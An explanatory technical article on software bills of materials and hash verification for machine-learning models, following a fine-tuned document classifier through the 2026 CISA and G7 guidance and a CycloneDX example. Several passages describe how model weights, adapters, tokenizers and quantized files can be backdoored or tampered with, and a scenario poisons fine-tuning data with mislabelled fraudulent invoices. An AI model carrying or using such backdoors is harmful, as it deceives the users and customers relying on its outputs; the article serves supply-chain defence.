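# Software Bills of Materials and Hash Verification of Model Weights in the Machine-Learning Supply Chain

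## What a bill of materials and a file hash tell you about a machine-learning system

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the components of a piece of software and the relations between them. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it changes when the contents change. Organisations that build or buy machine-learning systems use the SBOM to learn which parts a system has, and the hash to check that a file on disk is the one they expected. Both techniques come from ordinary software security and need some adapting to machine learning, where the most important part is usually a very large file of numbers that no programmer wrote.

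The SBOM descends from manufacturing parts lists. Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili (2026), in *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials*, trace its formal definition for software to work by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in 2018. They illustrate the need for SBOMs with Log4Shell, a vulnerability disclosed in December 2021 in a component that was a hidden dependency of more than 10 million software projects. A company with an SBOM for each of its products could look up the faulty component instead of having to search for it. Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021, made SBOMs part of US federal procurement. What agencies can require has changed since, most recently in January 2026.

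### A document classifier as the running example

A document-sorting service might be a Python application that receives a file, passes its text to a model and returns a label such as "invoice" or "contract". Besides its own code, the application needs the Python packages it imports, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model takes as input) and a configuration file that records the model's architecture and settings. The team behind the service made the model by fine-tuning someone else's general-purpose language model, which means they trained it further on a smaller dataset of labelled documents.

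The model has 7 billion learned parameters, also called weights. At 2 bytes each, they take up 14 GB. A file that large is awkward to move and load, so the team saves the weights as four shards of about 3.5 GB each. In the widely used Transformers library, a small index file maps each parameter name to the shard that holds it, as Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains. Whoever saves the weights chooses how to split them. Another Hugging Face guide splits a different 7-billion-parameter model into six shards, with a limit of 5 GB per file. Saving the classifier again with a different limit changes the files but leaves every weight the same.

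Official definitions disagree about what counts as a component. Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) compared several in *Poking Around in the Dark* and found that an external programming interface counts under Executive Order 14028 but not under the rules of Germany's cybersecurity agency. They propose counting externally sourced parts that ship as executable code or execute at runtime, which leaves it unclear whether a file of pure numbers counts. For a machine-learning system, it is useful to define a component broadly as any entry in an SBOM, whether a library, a model, a dataset or a file. An SBOM that also records models, datasets and their properties is called an AI bill of materials (AIBOM).

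### From training to a running service

Google described three stages of building a machine-learning application when it announced the first stable version of an open-source library for signing models. One team trains a foundation model on large datasets, another fine-tunes it, and the result goes into an application. The teams often belong to different companies. Between stages, the model usually passes through a model hub, a repository for storing and sharing models. Some hubs are internal to a company. The largest public hub, Hugging Face, holds more than two million models.

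The document classifier's files are exposed at each step along this path. During training, anyone with write access to the original developer's machines can alter the weights, and no published copy exists yet to compare them with. After the upload, an attacker who steals the developer's hub credentials can substitute a different file under the same name. An attacker without credentials can publish a lookalike model under a nearly identical name, to catch users who mistype the original. The classifier's team typically downloads the model by name, and the same name can return different files a month later.

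Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the team cannot check the fine-tuned model against the original developer's files. Mislabelled or malicious documents in the fine-tuning dataset can also shape the model's behaviour. Finally, the team copies the model's four shards to internal storage and then to the server. An insider, or an intruder with an insider's access, could swap a shard in either place.

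Google describes how an attacker can alter a model's behaviour by slightly changing its weights, or use "architectural backdoors" to add behaviour that only particular inputs trigger. Some file formats also let an attacker hide code that runs as soon as a program opens the model. An attack need not change the weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how a malicious adapter, a small add-on to a model, changes the model's behaviour while the base weights stay intact, and how a tampered tokenizer changes the way dangerous strings are split. A team that protects only the classifier's four large files therefore leaves the small ones open to tampering.

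Many users then convert the model to run on modest hardware by quantizing it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the classifier would shrink from 14 GB to roughly 3.5 GB, and the conversion would replace every original file. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantized weights. None recorded the build environment (compiler, processor architecture, floating-point settings) that an outsider would need to reproduce the conversion byte for byte. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two settings missing from the published descriptions and regenerated seven of eight files exactly, so the break in the chain at this step comes largely from poor record-keeping.

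In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's scans had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models in use, in more than 5,000 repositories. Over 1,200 deployed applications referred to flagged models, and another 419 models had been fine-tuned from them. The researchers also mined the Python code for recurring patterns around these models and found no sign that developers verified where a model came from. This analysis would have missed checks in deployment scripts, and people who use flagged models may be less careful than most. Still, the code that loads a model is the last place to catch a swapped file, and developers in these projects seem not to have checked for one there.

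### Why a package scanner misses the weights

Most teams produce an SBOM with a scanner, a program that searches a project or container image for evidence of packages. Syft, a popular open-source scanner from Anchore, is typical. According to Anchore's *Capabilities*, it finds Python packages through requirements files, lock files (which pin exact package versions) and the metadata that an installer leaves beside each installed package. Reichmann and colleagues ran five scanners, including Syft, on 45 small test projects in six languages and then read the scanners' source code. All five relied heavily on such dependency lists. They found most of the packages installed by a package manager, but none detected a source file that the researchers had copied into a project.

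Applications usually load models without recording them in a dependency list. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case in which one line of Python passes a language model's name to a loading function, and the library fetches the files. The requirements file would list the library, but the model's name would appear only as a string in the code, with no version or hash. Likewise, a scanner that reads the document classifier's `requirements.txt` would report the library but miss the 14 GB it loads. Only 21.2% of the 401 open-source projects in the study documented their models anywhere outside the code.

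The scanner Syft now detects `.gguf` and `.safetensors` files, two common formats for weights. If a service downloads its model at start-up, however, an earlier scan of the container image will miss it. Anchore's tools, which include Syft, also don't scan models for vulnerabilities. According to an older copy of Syft's documentation on pkg.go.dev, it records hashes by default only for files that belong to a package it has discovered, so it would omit the hash of a loose shard.

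*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the current baseline from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, covers AI software but allows an SBOM to leave out non-code files. A supplier could read that as permission to leave out the weights. Separate, voluntary guidance from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) addresses this by adding entries for models and datasets, each with its hash.

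### Four questions and the tool for each

People who ask for "a secure model" tend to treat four different questions as one, and a tool that is enough to answer one question may be no help with another.

| Question | What answers it | In the document classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the system? | An SBOM, extended to an AIBOM for the model and data | A list of the packages, tokenizer, configuration file, dataset, original model and fine-tuned model |
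| Are these the same bytes? | A digest compared with a reference digest | The four shards on the server match the four that the team saved |
| Who vouches for them? | A digital signature, with a provenance record for how they came about | The fine-tuning team approved these shards and recorded the model and data behind them |
| Is the model safe? | Testing and review; neither an SBOM nor a hash | The labels are right on new documents, including ones written to mislead |

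The second row depends on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a fixed-length output called the digest. Nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same digest. SHA-256 is the usual choice. Its digest of "abc" begins `ba7816bf` and is 64 characters long, the same length as its digest of a 3.5 GB shard. Changing one of the 112 billion bits in the classifier's weights changes the digest of the shard that contains it, but not the digests of the other three.

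A digest becomes useful when the team compares it with a reference digest that a trusted source provides for the same file. If the team copies the reference digest from the web page that serves the download, an attacker who controls the page can replace both the file and the digest, and the comparison will still succeed.

A digital signature addresses that weakness by showing that a given key or identity approved exactly these bytes. An attacker who alters the file cannot produce a valid new signature without the signer's key. One signature can cover the whole model if the signer applies it to a manifest, a list of the files in the package with the digest of each. OpenSSF, the industry foundation that hosts the signing library, recommends checking the signature when a model is uploaded to a hub, selected for deployment and used as input to another model. Google adds the condition that the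 training infrastructure itself was sound. If an intruder changed the weights before the developer signed them, the signature covers the altered weights.

A signature also does not record how the file was made. That information is the file's provenance, which covers who made it, by what process and from which inputs. Liu and Tsai show why the two should stay separate. Someone who plants a backdoor while quantizing a model can still give the result a valid signature. The signature proves that the file came from the holder of that key, but not that it is a faithful conversion of the original.

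None of this answers the fourth question. Google calls models "an uninspectable collection of weights", and a digest doesn't help anyone read them. A harmful model matches its reference digest every time, just as a harmless one does. A mismatch proves little about harm either, since saving the same weights in six shards instead of four causes one. Promoters of bills of materials don't claim more than this. CISA describes an SBOM on its own as data about components, and the G7 group calls an SBOM for AI insufficient by itself. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AIBOM with signatures on every part, but cautions that "trusted" in its scheme does not mean secure.

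Suppose a disgruntled employee labelled a few hundred fraudulent invoices in the fine-tuning dataset as routine correspondence. The team trains on the dataset, hashes the four shards, signs the manifest and lists everything in an AIBOM. A customer who checks all of it will find that the inventory is complete, the digests match and the signature is valid, but the service will keep classifying fraudulent invoices as routine correspondence until somebody tests it on documents of that kind.

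## Decide what the bill of materials must record

The team behind the document classifier can use two published lists to decide what its SBOM should record. The 2026 Minimum Elements, which CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and 15 agencies from other countries published on 29 July 2026, cover all software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wrote a list for AI systems, meant to supplement a general one. Neither list creates a legal duty, and what a US federal buyer may demand depends on procurement policy. The two lists are mostly compatible, but they leave it unclear whether an SBOM must include a hash of the model's weights.

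### The 17 fields of the general list

The general list replaces the seven fields in the US Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), which Executive Order 14028 had called for. They were the supplier's name, the component's name, its version, other unique identifiers, the dependency relationship, the author of the SBOM and a timestamp. Most were meant to identify a component well enough for someone to look it up in a vulnerability or licence database.

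CISA and its partners kept all seven fields from 2021, renamed some and added ten. Nine of the 17 fields describe the SBOM document: its author, the author's digital signature, the name and version of the data format, the name and version of the tool, the generation context, the timestamp and the version of the SBOM. Of these, only the author and timestamp were among the 2021 fields. The other eight fields describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers and dependency relationship, plus three new fields for its licence, hash value and hash algorithm.

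The signature covers the SBOM, not the model. The generation context records whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the build, which determines what data the author could see. For the classifier, a scan of the source code would find the packages the team requested, while a scan of the finished container image would find the packages the installer added. A reader who sees "before build" therefore knows that the installed packages may differ from those listed.

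The version field is hard to fill in for models because a model on a hub often has no version number, only a commit hash that identifies one state of its repository. CISA's *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2025), a draft for public comment, would have let the SBOM's author substitute the file's creation date. Under the final text, the author instead marks the version as unknown. The commit hash is still worth recording as an identifier.

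In a preliminary 2021 proposal, NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that led the early work on SBOMs, included a component hash among the baseline fields. The final 2021 list only recommended one. The department explained that a tool cannot hash a component it can't access directly, and that an executable differs from the source package it was built from. It noted that hashing a single file is straightforward.

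Part of this difficulty remains. BSA's *Response to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's Request for Comment*, from a trade association of software companies, asked whether a producer following the 2025 draft should hash a zipped archive or the individual files inside it. The final text does not specify which. Much the same question applies to the classifier, whose model is one component split into four shards. The simplest solution is to give each shard its own entry and digest, grouped under the entry for the model.

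### Dependencies, gaps and new releases

Under the 2021 rules, an SBOM could list only the top-level dependencies, as long as it gave enough detail to trace the rest. CISA and its partners now ask for every component, including transitive dependencies, the packages that other packages need. The classifier's SBOM must therefore list both the Transformers library and the packages it depends on, such as the one that reads `.safetensors` files. If the application contains two versions of one package, each gets its own entry. The team may link to a supplier's SBOM instead of copying it, provided the recipient can open the link.

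The coverage rule favors fuller component lists, even though it includes the sentence "There is no minimum depth". The agencies dropped the old top-level minimum because better tools have made fuller lists feasible. They also give a useful test of coverage. If a component is missing from the SBOM, the recipient should be able to conclude that a newly reported vulnerability in that component does not affect them.

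When a field has no value, the author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. The 2021 list had a rule only for dependencies that the author could not fully list, and it did not distinguish unknown information from withheld information.

The new distinction between unknown and withheld data depends on what the SBOM's author knows. If the developer of the base model (the general-purpose model that the classifier's team fine-tuned) keeps its training data secret, the team marks that data as unknown. If the team leaves out its own labelled documents because they contain customers' invoices, it should mark them as withheld. Recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete when its author withholds essential data about a component, and the author should have a process for answering questions about redacted security information.

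Every new version of the software needs a new SBOM, and so does every correction to an existing SBOM. The SBOM version field distinguishes the two cases. If the team retrains the classifier and releases it as version 1.5.0, the new release gets its own SBOM, numbered 1.0. If the team later finds that it recorded the wrong licence in that SBOM, the classifier stays at 1.5.0 and the SBOM moves to 1.1.

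This rule covers model updates, but an automated pipeline can miss them. The agencies ask for a new SBOM with each "build or release", and they define a build as a process that makes source code executable. Replacing four shards on a server updates the software without such a process, so a pipeline that generates an SBOM only when the code changes would not generate one. The team should have the pipeline generate one when the weights change too.

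### What the G7 list adds for models and data

The general list has no fields specific to AI. CISA and its partners acknowledge that these fields may not capture every part of an AI system. They mention model cards and data cards (the descriptions that developers publish with models and datasets) as examples of useful extra information, and refer readers to the G7 text, which arranges 50 elements in seven clusters.

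| Cluster | Elements | What it would hold for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the SBOM, when and with which tool |
| System level properties | 9 | The sorting service as a whole: its parts, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | The fine-tuned model and the base model |
| Datasets properties | 10 | The labelled documents, and any known data behind the base model |
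| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the service, and a link to a hardware inventory if one exists |
| Security properties | 4 | Access controls, input filters, certifications and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Robustness benchmarks, uptime and response times |

Seven of the 13 model elements repeat the general component fields for a model: name, identifier, version, producer, licence, hash value and hash algorithm. The other six are a timestamp, a description, model properties, input-output properties, training properties and external references. The description covers the model's abilities, known limitations and lineage (the models it came from). The model properties include the number of parameters and the architecture. The training properties would record that the team used supervised fine-tuning.

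Recording lineage captures a relationship that was dropped from the general list between the draft and the final version. CISA's 2025 draft counted two kinds of dependency, one in which a component includes another and one in which it is "largely derived from" another. In the final version, CISA and its partners kept only a narrower kind, in which a component needs another to operate. The classifier has a full set of weights and runs without the base model, so by this definition it does not depend on the base model. If the team had instead trained an adapter, the service would need the base weights at runtime, and the base model would count as a dependency. Whether the SBOM lists the base model would therefore depend on how the team fine-tuned it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group kept the wording about derivation, so its list covers the base model in both cases.

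The lists also differ in how they record who made a model. The general list allows one producer per component, to distinguish components that share a name but come from different organisations. The G7 list allows several producers and suggests naming the companies involved in pre-training, post-training or fine-tuning. For the classifier, the general list's producer field can hold the team's company, and the G7 element can also name the base model's developer.

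For datasets, the G7 list includes a hash "over the dataset file", along with elements such as provenance, sensitivity and licence. It has no element for a dataset's version, so unless the identifier points to a fixed revision, only the hash shows which version of the data the team trained on. The list has an element for the hash algorithm for models but not for datasets, though the team should record it for datasets too. If the labelled documents sit in thousands of separate files, the team also has to decide what counts as "the dataset file", as it did with the shards.

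The G7 working group describes its voluntary AI elements as an addition to the general ones, because AI systems are software too. A team that fills in only the AI elements would leave out most of the classifier's packages. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects the list to adapt as AI develops. Contracts can still make voluntary guidance binding, and in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis predicts that companies and governments will request more AIBOMs. The firm also notes an overlap with the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, so some suppliers will have to gather part of this information anyway.

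### Whether weights count as an executable artefact

It is unclear whether the component hash in the general list covers model weights. The list defines it as the result of applying a hash algorithm "to an executable component artifact". A weights file in the safetensors format contains numbers and a short header describing them, which a program reads and uses in calculations, but nothing in the file runs. The exemption for non-code files adds to the doubt. The wording in the 2025 draft, a hash of "the software component", could more easily be read to include weights.

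On a strict reading, whether model weights count as executable would depend on the file format. Python's pickle format, which many older models use, can carry hidden code, so a pickle file is arguably executable. The case is much weaker for the same weights in safetensors, a format designed to prevent this. A supplier who switched to the safer format would therefore have less reason to publish a hash.

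The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group uses the same definition, including the words "executable component artifact", in its entry for the model hash, and gives "The hash of the weights or model file" as an example. CISA and the German, French, Italian, Canadian and Japanese agencies put their names to both lists. The G7 list appeared on 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, 11 weeks before the general one. Since the same agencies backed both lists within so short a time, the phrase probably covers weights in the general list too.

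The better reading is therefore that weights count, but it isn't safe to rely on, because the working group calls its examples illustrative and the general list refers to the G7 text only as further information on AI. A supplier who left out the weights could point to the plain meaning of "executable" and to the exemption for non-code files.

Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI (2025), adopted clearer wording in its own SBOM guideline in September 2024, when it replaced the hash of the "executable" component with a hash of the "deployable" component. According to FOSSA, a vendor of SBOM tools, the agency also added a separate field that marks each component as "executable" or "non-executable". A shard of model weights would fit easily under those rules, with a hash and the value "non-executable".

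Suppose the classifier's team follows only the general list and reads it narrowly. It lists the application and all its packages, with hashes, but leaves out the four shards and the labelled documents because they aren't code. It also leaves out the base model because the service runs without it. The SBOM arguably meets the general list, yet it omits the 14 GB of weights that do the sorting. A year later, a researcher finds a backdoor in the base model. A customer searches the SBOM, doesn't find the base model and concludes, using the agencies' coverage test, that the classifier is unaffected, even though the backdoor may have survived fine-tuning.

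A team that lists the model but not its hash has the smaller problem of explaining the empty field. The general list allows two explanations, unknown and withheld, and has no option for "not applicable". Neither fits well, because the team has no reason to withhold the digests and can compute all four from the weights on its own disk, which is easier than explaining why they are missing.

Both lists are minimums, so an SBOM can record more than they require. It should list the models and datasets as components, include a hash of every shard, and name the base model as the source of the fine-tuned one. It should also list the tokenizer and configuration file. The general list expressly allows security-relevant files such as configuration files. A customer who wants hashes of the weights should request them explicitly, because an SBOM that "meets the 2026 Minimum Elements" may not include them.

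### The classifier's entries

The tables below cover the 17 general fields, the six further model elements from the G7 list, and the hash and provenance of the datasets. They apply to a case where the team downloaded the base model from a public hub and kept a copy. The base model's developer published a licence and a short description, but no version number or details of the training data.

The team may be able to fill in a field even when the component comes from a third party. It can compute the base model's digests from its own copy, although these show only what it received, not what the developer meant to publish. If the team had fine-tuned the model through a hosted service and never held the files, it would have to mark the hash as unknown. The G7 list mentions "unknown" for only a few elements, such as a model's version and hash, but it makes sense to use the word for missing dataset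 information too.

The team knows everything that describes the SBOM document, so none of these nine entries should be unknown:

| Document field | Value | New since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM author | The company's full name | No |
| SBOM author signature | A signature over the finished SBOM with the company's key | Yes |
| SBOM data format name | CycloneDX | Yes |
| SBOM data format version | A version that its maintainers have not deprecated | Yes |
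| SBOM generation context | After build | Yes |
| SBOM timestamp | 2026-12-01T09:30:00Z | No |
| SBOM tool name | Syft | Yes |
| SBOM tool version | The version number that Syft reports | Yes |
| SBOM version | 1.0 | Yes |

The gaps appear in the entries for the base model and its data:

| Field | Fine-tuned classifier | Third-party base model |
|---|---|---|
| Component name | `document-classifier` | The developer's name for the model |
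| Component producer | The team's company | The developer; unknown if nobody can tell who made the model |
| Component version | 1.5.0 | **Unknown** |
| Component identifiers | An internal identifier | A package URL and the hub's commit hash |
| Component dependency relationship | Part of the sorting service; derived from the base model | Source of the classifier; any earlier model **unknown** |
| Component licence | The company's proprietary terms | The licence identifier from the hub |
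| Component hash value | Four digests, one per shard | Digests computed from the team's copy; unknown if it never had the files |
| Component hash algorithm | `sha-256` | `sha-256` |
| Model timestamp | The date of the last fine-tuning run | The date of the downloaded revision |
| Model description | Sorts business documents; known weaknesses; fine-tuned from the base model | The developer's description; lineage **unknown** |
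| Model properties | 7 billion parameters; the architecture in the configuration file | 7 billion parameters; the same architecture |
| Model input-output properties | Text in, label out; the tokenizer used | Text in, text out; the tokenizer used |
| Model training properties | Supervised fine-tuning on labelled documents | **Unknown**, apart from anything the developer published |
| Model external references | The team's documentation | The model card on the hub |
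| Dataset hash | A digest of the labelled-document file | **Unknown** |
| Dataset provenance | Where the documents came from and who labelled them, or "withheld" | **Unknown** |

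## Generate a CycloneDX bill of materials for a machine-learning application

Now that the classifier's team has decided what to record, it needs a format that a customer's software can read. CycloneDX is one of the two in wide use. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, started it in 2017, and the standards body Ecma International publishes it as ECMA-424. The work goes in this order:

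1. Fix the boundary of the system.
2. Scan the built container image for packages.
3. Add the model and the datasets.
4. Record dependencies and ancestry.
5. Merge the pieces into one file.
6. Validate the file against the CycloneDX schema.
7. Store the file with the release.

A scanner does most of the second step. The third and fourth steps take more judgement, because the facts about a model are spread across several places and some are known only to the team.

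### CycloneDX 1.7 or SPDX 3.0

CycloneDX has covered machine learning since version 1.5, released in June 2023. That version introduced the ML-BOM, the format's name for an AIBOM, with component types for models and data and a structured model card. The card's layout derives from Google's TensorFlow Model Card Toolkit, according to the documentation of SBoM, a code library for the format. Version 1.6, released in April 2024, dealt mainly with cryptographic assets and attestations, but CycloneDX's *Releases* also lists a new field for a component's manufacturer, which is useful for models. According to the security vendor ReversingLabs, version 1.6 also added data on the environmental impact of AI development.

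The current version of CycloneDX is 1.7, released in October 2025. The release focused on cryptography, intellectual property and control over who may receive an SBOM. Ecma International adopted it that December as the second edition of its standard, the *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). CycloneDX has announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval to follow in December. It has promised that existing SBOMs will continue to work, so a team loses little by starting with 1.7.

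The other format is SPDX, a Linux Foundation project. SPDX 3.0 consists of nine profiles, including one for AI and one for datasets, and only the core profile is mandatory. SPDX describes a system as a graph in which every link has a named type, so a link from a model to a dataset can have the type `trainedOn`. Bennet (2026) reports in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* that the number of link types has grown from 59 to 76. CycloneDX records the same information in separate places, with dependencies in one list, ancestry in the derived component's entry and training data in the model card.

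Safronov and colleagues criticise how both formats handle data. They object that SPDX treats datasets as ordinary external files, but this doesn't fit version 3.0, whose *Dataset* profile covers how a dataset was prepared, its characteristics and how to access it. They also object that CycloneDX can neither bind a dataset to a particular model nor record its role in training. CycloneDX can bind a dataset to a model, through a reference in the model card, but the objection about roles is fair, because the card has one list of datasets, with no separate places for training data and test data.

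CycloneDX is more convenient for the classifier. The team has one model and one dataset of its own, the model card holds most of the required information in one object, and the tools that read model hubs write this format. SPDX suits a system with many datasets in different roles, or a buyer who cares most about licences. Its Dataset profile requires every dataset to have exactly one declared licence (what the publisher states) and one concluded licence (what the SBOM's author believes after checking). A team that chooses SPDX should use 3.0 for now. That version is under ballot as a draft international standard (ISO, 2026), while 3.1 is only a release candidate for testing, and its features may still change (SPDX, 2026).

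A customer may insist on CycloneDX or on SPDX. *The State of SBOM Tools* (2025), which classifies 170 tools by function, lists the CycloneDX command-line tool as able to translate between the two formats. The team should inspect a translated file before sending it, because the formats keep model cards and ancestry in different places.

### Fix the boundary and scan the image

The boundary determines the SBOM's subject, which CycloneDX records in `metadata.component`. The subject's parts go in the `components` list. Here, the subject is the document-sorting service, version 1.5.0, and its parts are the team's own code, the Python packages, the four shards and their index file, the tokenizer and the configuration file.

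The service also needs some components from outside the boundary, such as the graphics driver that the customer's server must supply. The team can list the driver and set `isExternal` to true, which marks a component that the product relies on but does not contain. If the service sent its documents to another company's model over the internet, the team would put that model in a separate list called `services`, with the endpoint's address and the direction of data flow. The team could not hash that model because it would not have the files.

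The packages used for fine-tuning are a harder case because they shaped the model but never reach the container. CycloneDX has a `formulation` section that describes how something was made, including how a model was trained. Ecma International lets a producer put this information in a separate document, linked from the SBOM, so that fewer people can open it. A team willing to disclose its packages but not its training recipe could do this.

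The team scans the finished container image to list the packages that ship. CycloneDX records the timing of the scan in `lifecycles`, where `post-build` corresponds to "after build" in the general list of minimum elements. If the service downloads its weights at start-up, the team also needs an inventory of the running server, with the phase `operations`. The field accepts several phases, so one SBOM can combine both inventories.

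The scan produces an entry for each package, usually with the type `library`, a name, a version and a package URL (purl). A purl combines the ecosystem, name and version in one string. For example, `pkg:pypi/safetensors@0.6.2` identifies version 0.6.2 of the safetensors package from PyPI, the Python Package Index. Packages in different ecosystems may share a name, so matching entries to a vulnerability database by purl is more reliable than matching by name alone.

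### Write the entries for the model and its data

Describing the model requires three of the 13 component types that CycloneDX defines: `machine-learning-model`, `data` and `file`. The following JSON is a complete CycloneDX document describing the classifier, its base model and the labelled documents. The digests and the commit hash are placeholders of the correct length.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
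  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "serialNumber": "urn:uuid:5f0c2f6e-8a41-4b7d-9c3e-2d1b7a6e4f90",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-12-01T09:30:00Z",
    "lifecycles": [{ "phase": "post-build" }],
    "component": {
      "bom-ref": "sorting-service",
      "type": "application",
      "name": "document-sorting-service",
      "version": "1.5.0"
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "bom-ref": "classifier",
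      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "document-classifier",
      "version": "1.5.0",
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "manufacturer": { "name": "Example Lab" },
            "name": "base-model",
            "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-model@0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef01234567",
            "externalReferences": [
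              { "type": "model-card", "url": "third-party/base-model-card.md" }
            ]
          }
        ]
      },
      "components": [
        {
          "type": "file",
          "name": "model-00001-of-00004.safetensors",
          "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef" }]
        },
        {
          "type": "file",
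          "name": "model-00002-of-00004.safetensors",
          "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef0" }]
        },
        {
          "type": "file",
          "name": "model-00003-of-00004.safetensors",
          "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "23456789abcdef0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef01" }]
        },
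        {
          "type": "file",
          "name": "model-00004-of-00004.safetensors",
          "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "3456789abcdef0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef012" }]
        }
      ],
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "approach": { "type": "supervised" },
          "task": "text-classification",
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "labelled-documents" }]
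        }
      }
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "labelled-documents",
      "type": "data",
      "name": "labelled-documents",
      "scope": "excluded",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "456789abcdef0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef0123" }],
      "data": [{ "type": "dataset", "classification": "confidential" }]
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "sorting-service", "dependsOn": ["classifier"] },
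    { "ref": "classifier" },
    { "ref": "labelled-documents" }
  ]
}
```

The `bomFormat` and `specVersion` fields give the document's format and the version of that format. The `serialNumber` identifies the SBOM, and `version` counts its revisions. CycloneDX accepts only whole numbers for `version`, so an SBOM the team calls 1.0 becomes `1`, and its first correction becomes `2` instead of 1.1. A correction keeps the same serial number, while the SBOM for a new release of the classifier gets a new one and starts again at version `1`.

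Under `metadata`, `timestamp` gives the time the team created the SBOM, and `lifecycles` gives the lifecycle phase. `component` describes the SBOM's subject, the sorting service. The component's `bom-ref` is a label that other entries can use to refer to it, and it must be unique within the file.

**The model and its ancestor.** The next entry gives the classifier's label, type, name and version. Its `pedigree` field records where the model came from, with the base model listed under `ancestors` as a component with its own fields. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* puts the base of a text-to-speech model in the same place. In the classifier's entry, the base model's `manufacturer` is the company that created it. If the team had downloaded a copy uploaded by someone else, the uploader would go in a separate `supplier` field.

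The base model has no version number, so its `purl` pins it to one commit on Hugging Face. The external reference points to a copy of the model card that the team saved with its download, because the developer can edit the card on the hub at any time. An external reference can also include a hash of the document it points to.

The file is valid without the version, but under the general list, it should be marked as unknown. Any CycloneDX component can have `properties`, which are free-form name-value pairs, so the team could add one to record this. The team should tell recipients what the property's name means.

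For an adapter, which needs its base model at runtime, the team would instead give the base model its own entry in the main `components` list and name it under the adapter's `dependsOn`. Customers should also check that their search tools read `ancestors`, because a search limited to the main list would miss a compromised base model that the SBOM lists only under `ancestors`.

The inner `components` list holds the four shards, each with a name, a hash algorithm and a digest. CycloneDX nests the parts that a component contains and lists dependencies elsewhere. In the `modelCard`, `approach` records that the team trained on labelled examples, `task` records what the model does, and `datasets` points to the labelled documents through their `bom-ref`.

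A full model card also has fields for the architecture, inputs and outputs, intended users, known limitations, fairness assessments and test results. Each test result is listed with a confidence interval and the slice of data it applies to. CycloneDX gives the example of a 3.2% word error rate on general English, with an interval of 3.0% to 3.5%. The classifier's team could report accuracy on invoices and on contracts separately, which would be more informative to a customer than one overall figure.

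**The dataset.** The labelled training documents have the type `data`, a digest and a `data` object that classifies them as a confidential dataset. Their `scope` is `excluded`, which CycloneDX uses for tests and other non-runtime purposes, because the service doesn't need them to run. If the scope were missing, readers should assume that the documents are necessary at runtime.

The last block, `dependencies`, records that the sorting service depends on the classifier. The other two entries have no `dependsOn`, which in CycloneDX declares that those components have no dependencies. If a component is missing from the block, its dependencies are unknown.

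The fragment omits many items on the general list, such as licences, the SBOM's author and the scanner's name. It also omits the index file, the configuration file and the tokenizer, whose entries can follow the same pattern as those for the shards. The registered CycloneDX property `cdx:ai-ml:model:tokenizer` marks a component as a tokenizer.

### One model, four digests

The nested entries keep each digest with its file name. Putting all four digests in the model's own `hashes` list looks simpler, and the schema allows it, but a hash entry holds only an algorithm and a value, so the file names would be lost. A customer could still try each digest against each file, but that check would pass even if two shards had swapped names. A program that expects one digest per algorithm might also compare only the first.

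Nested `file` entries avoid this, and they let a customer see from the SBOM alone which shard has changed. However, they make the SBOM longer, because each shard adds several lines and a very large model may have hundreds of shards.

Alternatively, the team can list the digests of the model's files in a manifest. The SBOM then needs only the manifest's digest, either on a nested `file` entry or on an external reference. If someone alters a shard, its digest no longer matches the one in the manifest, and if they alter the manifest to hide this, the manifest's digest no longer matches the one in the SBOM. However, customers have to receive the manifest along with the SBOM, and the team has to preserve the manifest byte for byte.

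Nested entries are the better choice for four shards. A manifest suits the labelled documents if they are stored in thousands of separate files, and it makes clear what "the dataset file" means. The team can use both methods for the same model, which makes sense if it already has a manifest to sign.

### Merge, validate and store

The team now has two files: the scanner's list of packages and the model description the team wrote. The CycloneDX command-line tool can merge them. If the scanner used an older version of the format, the team should convert the scanner's file first.

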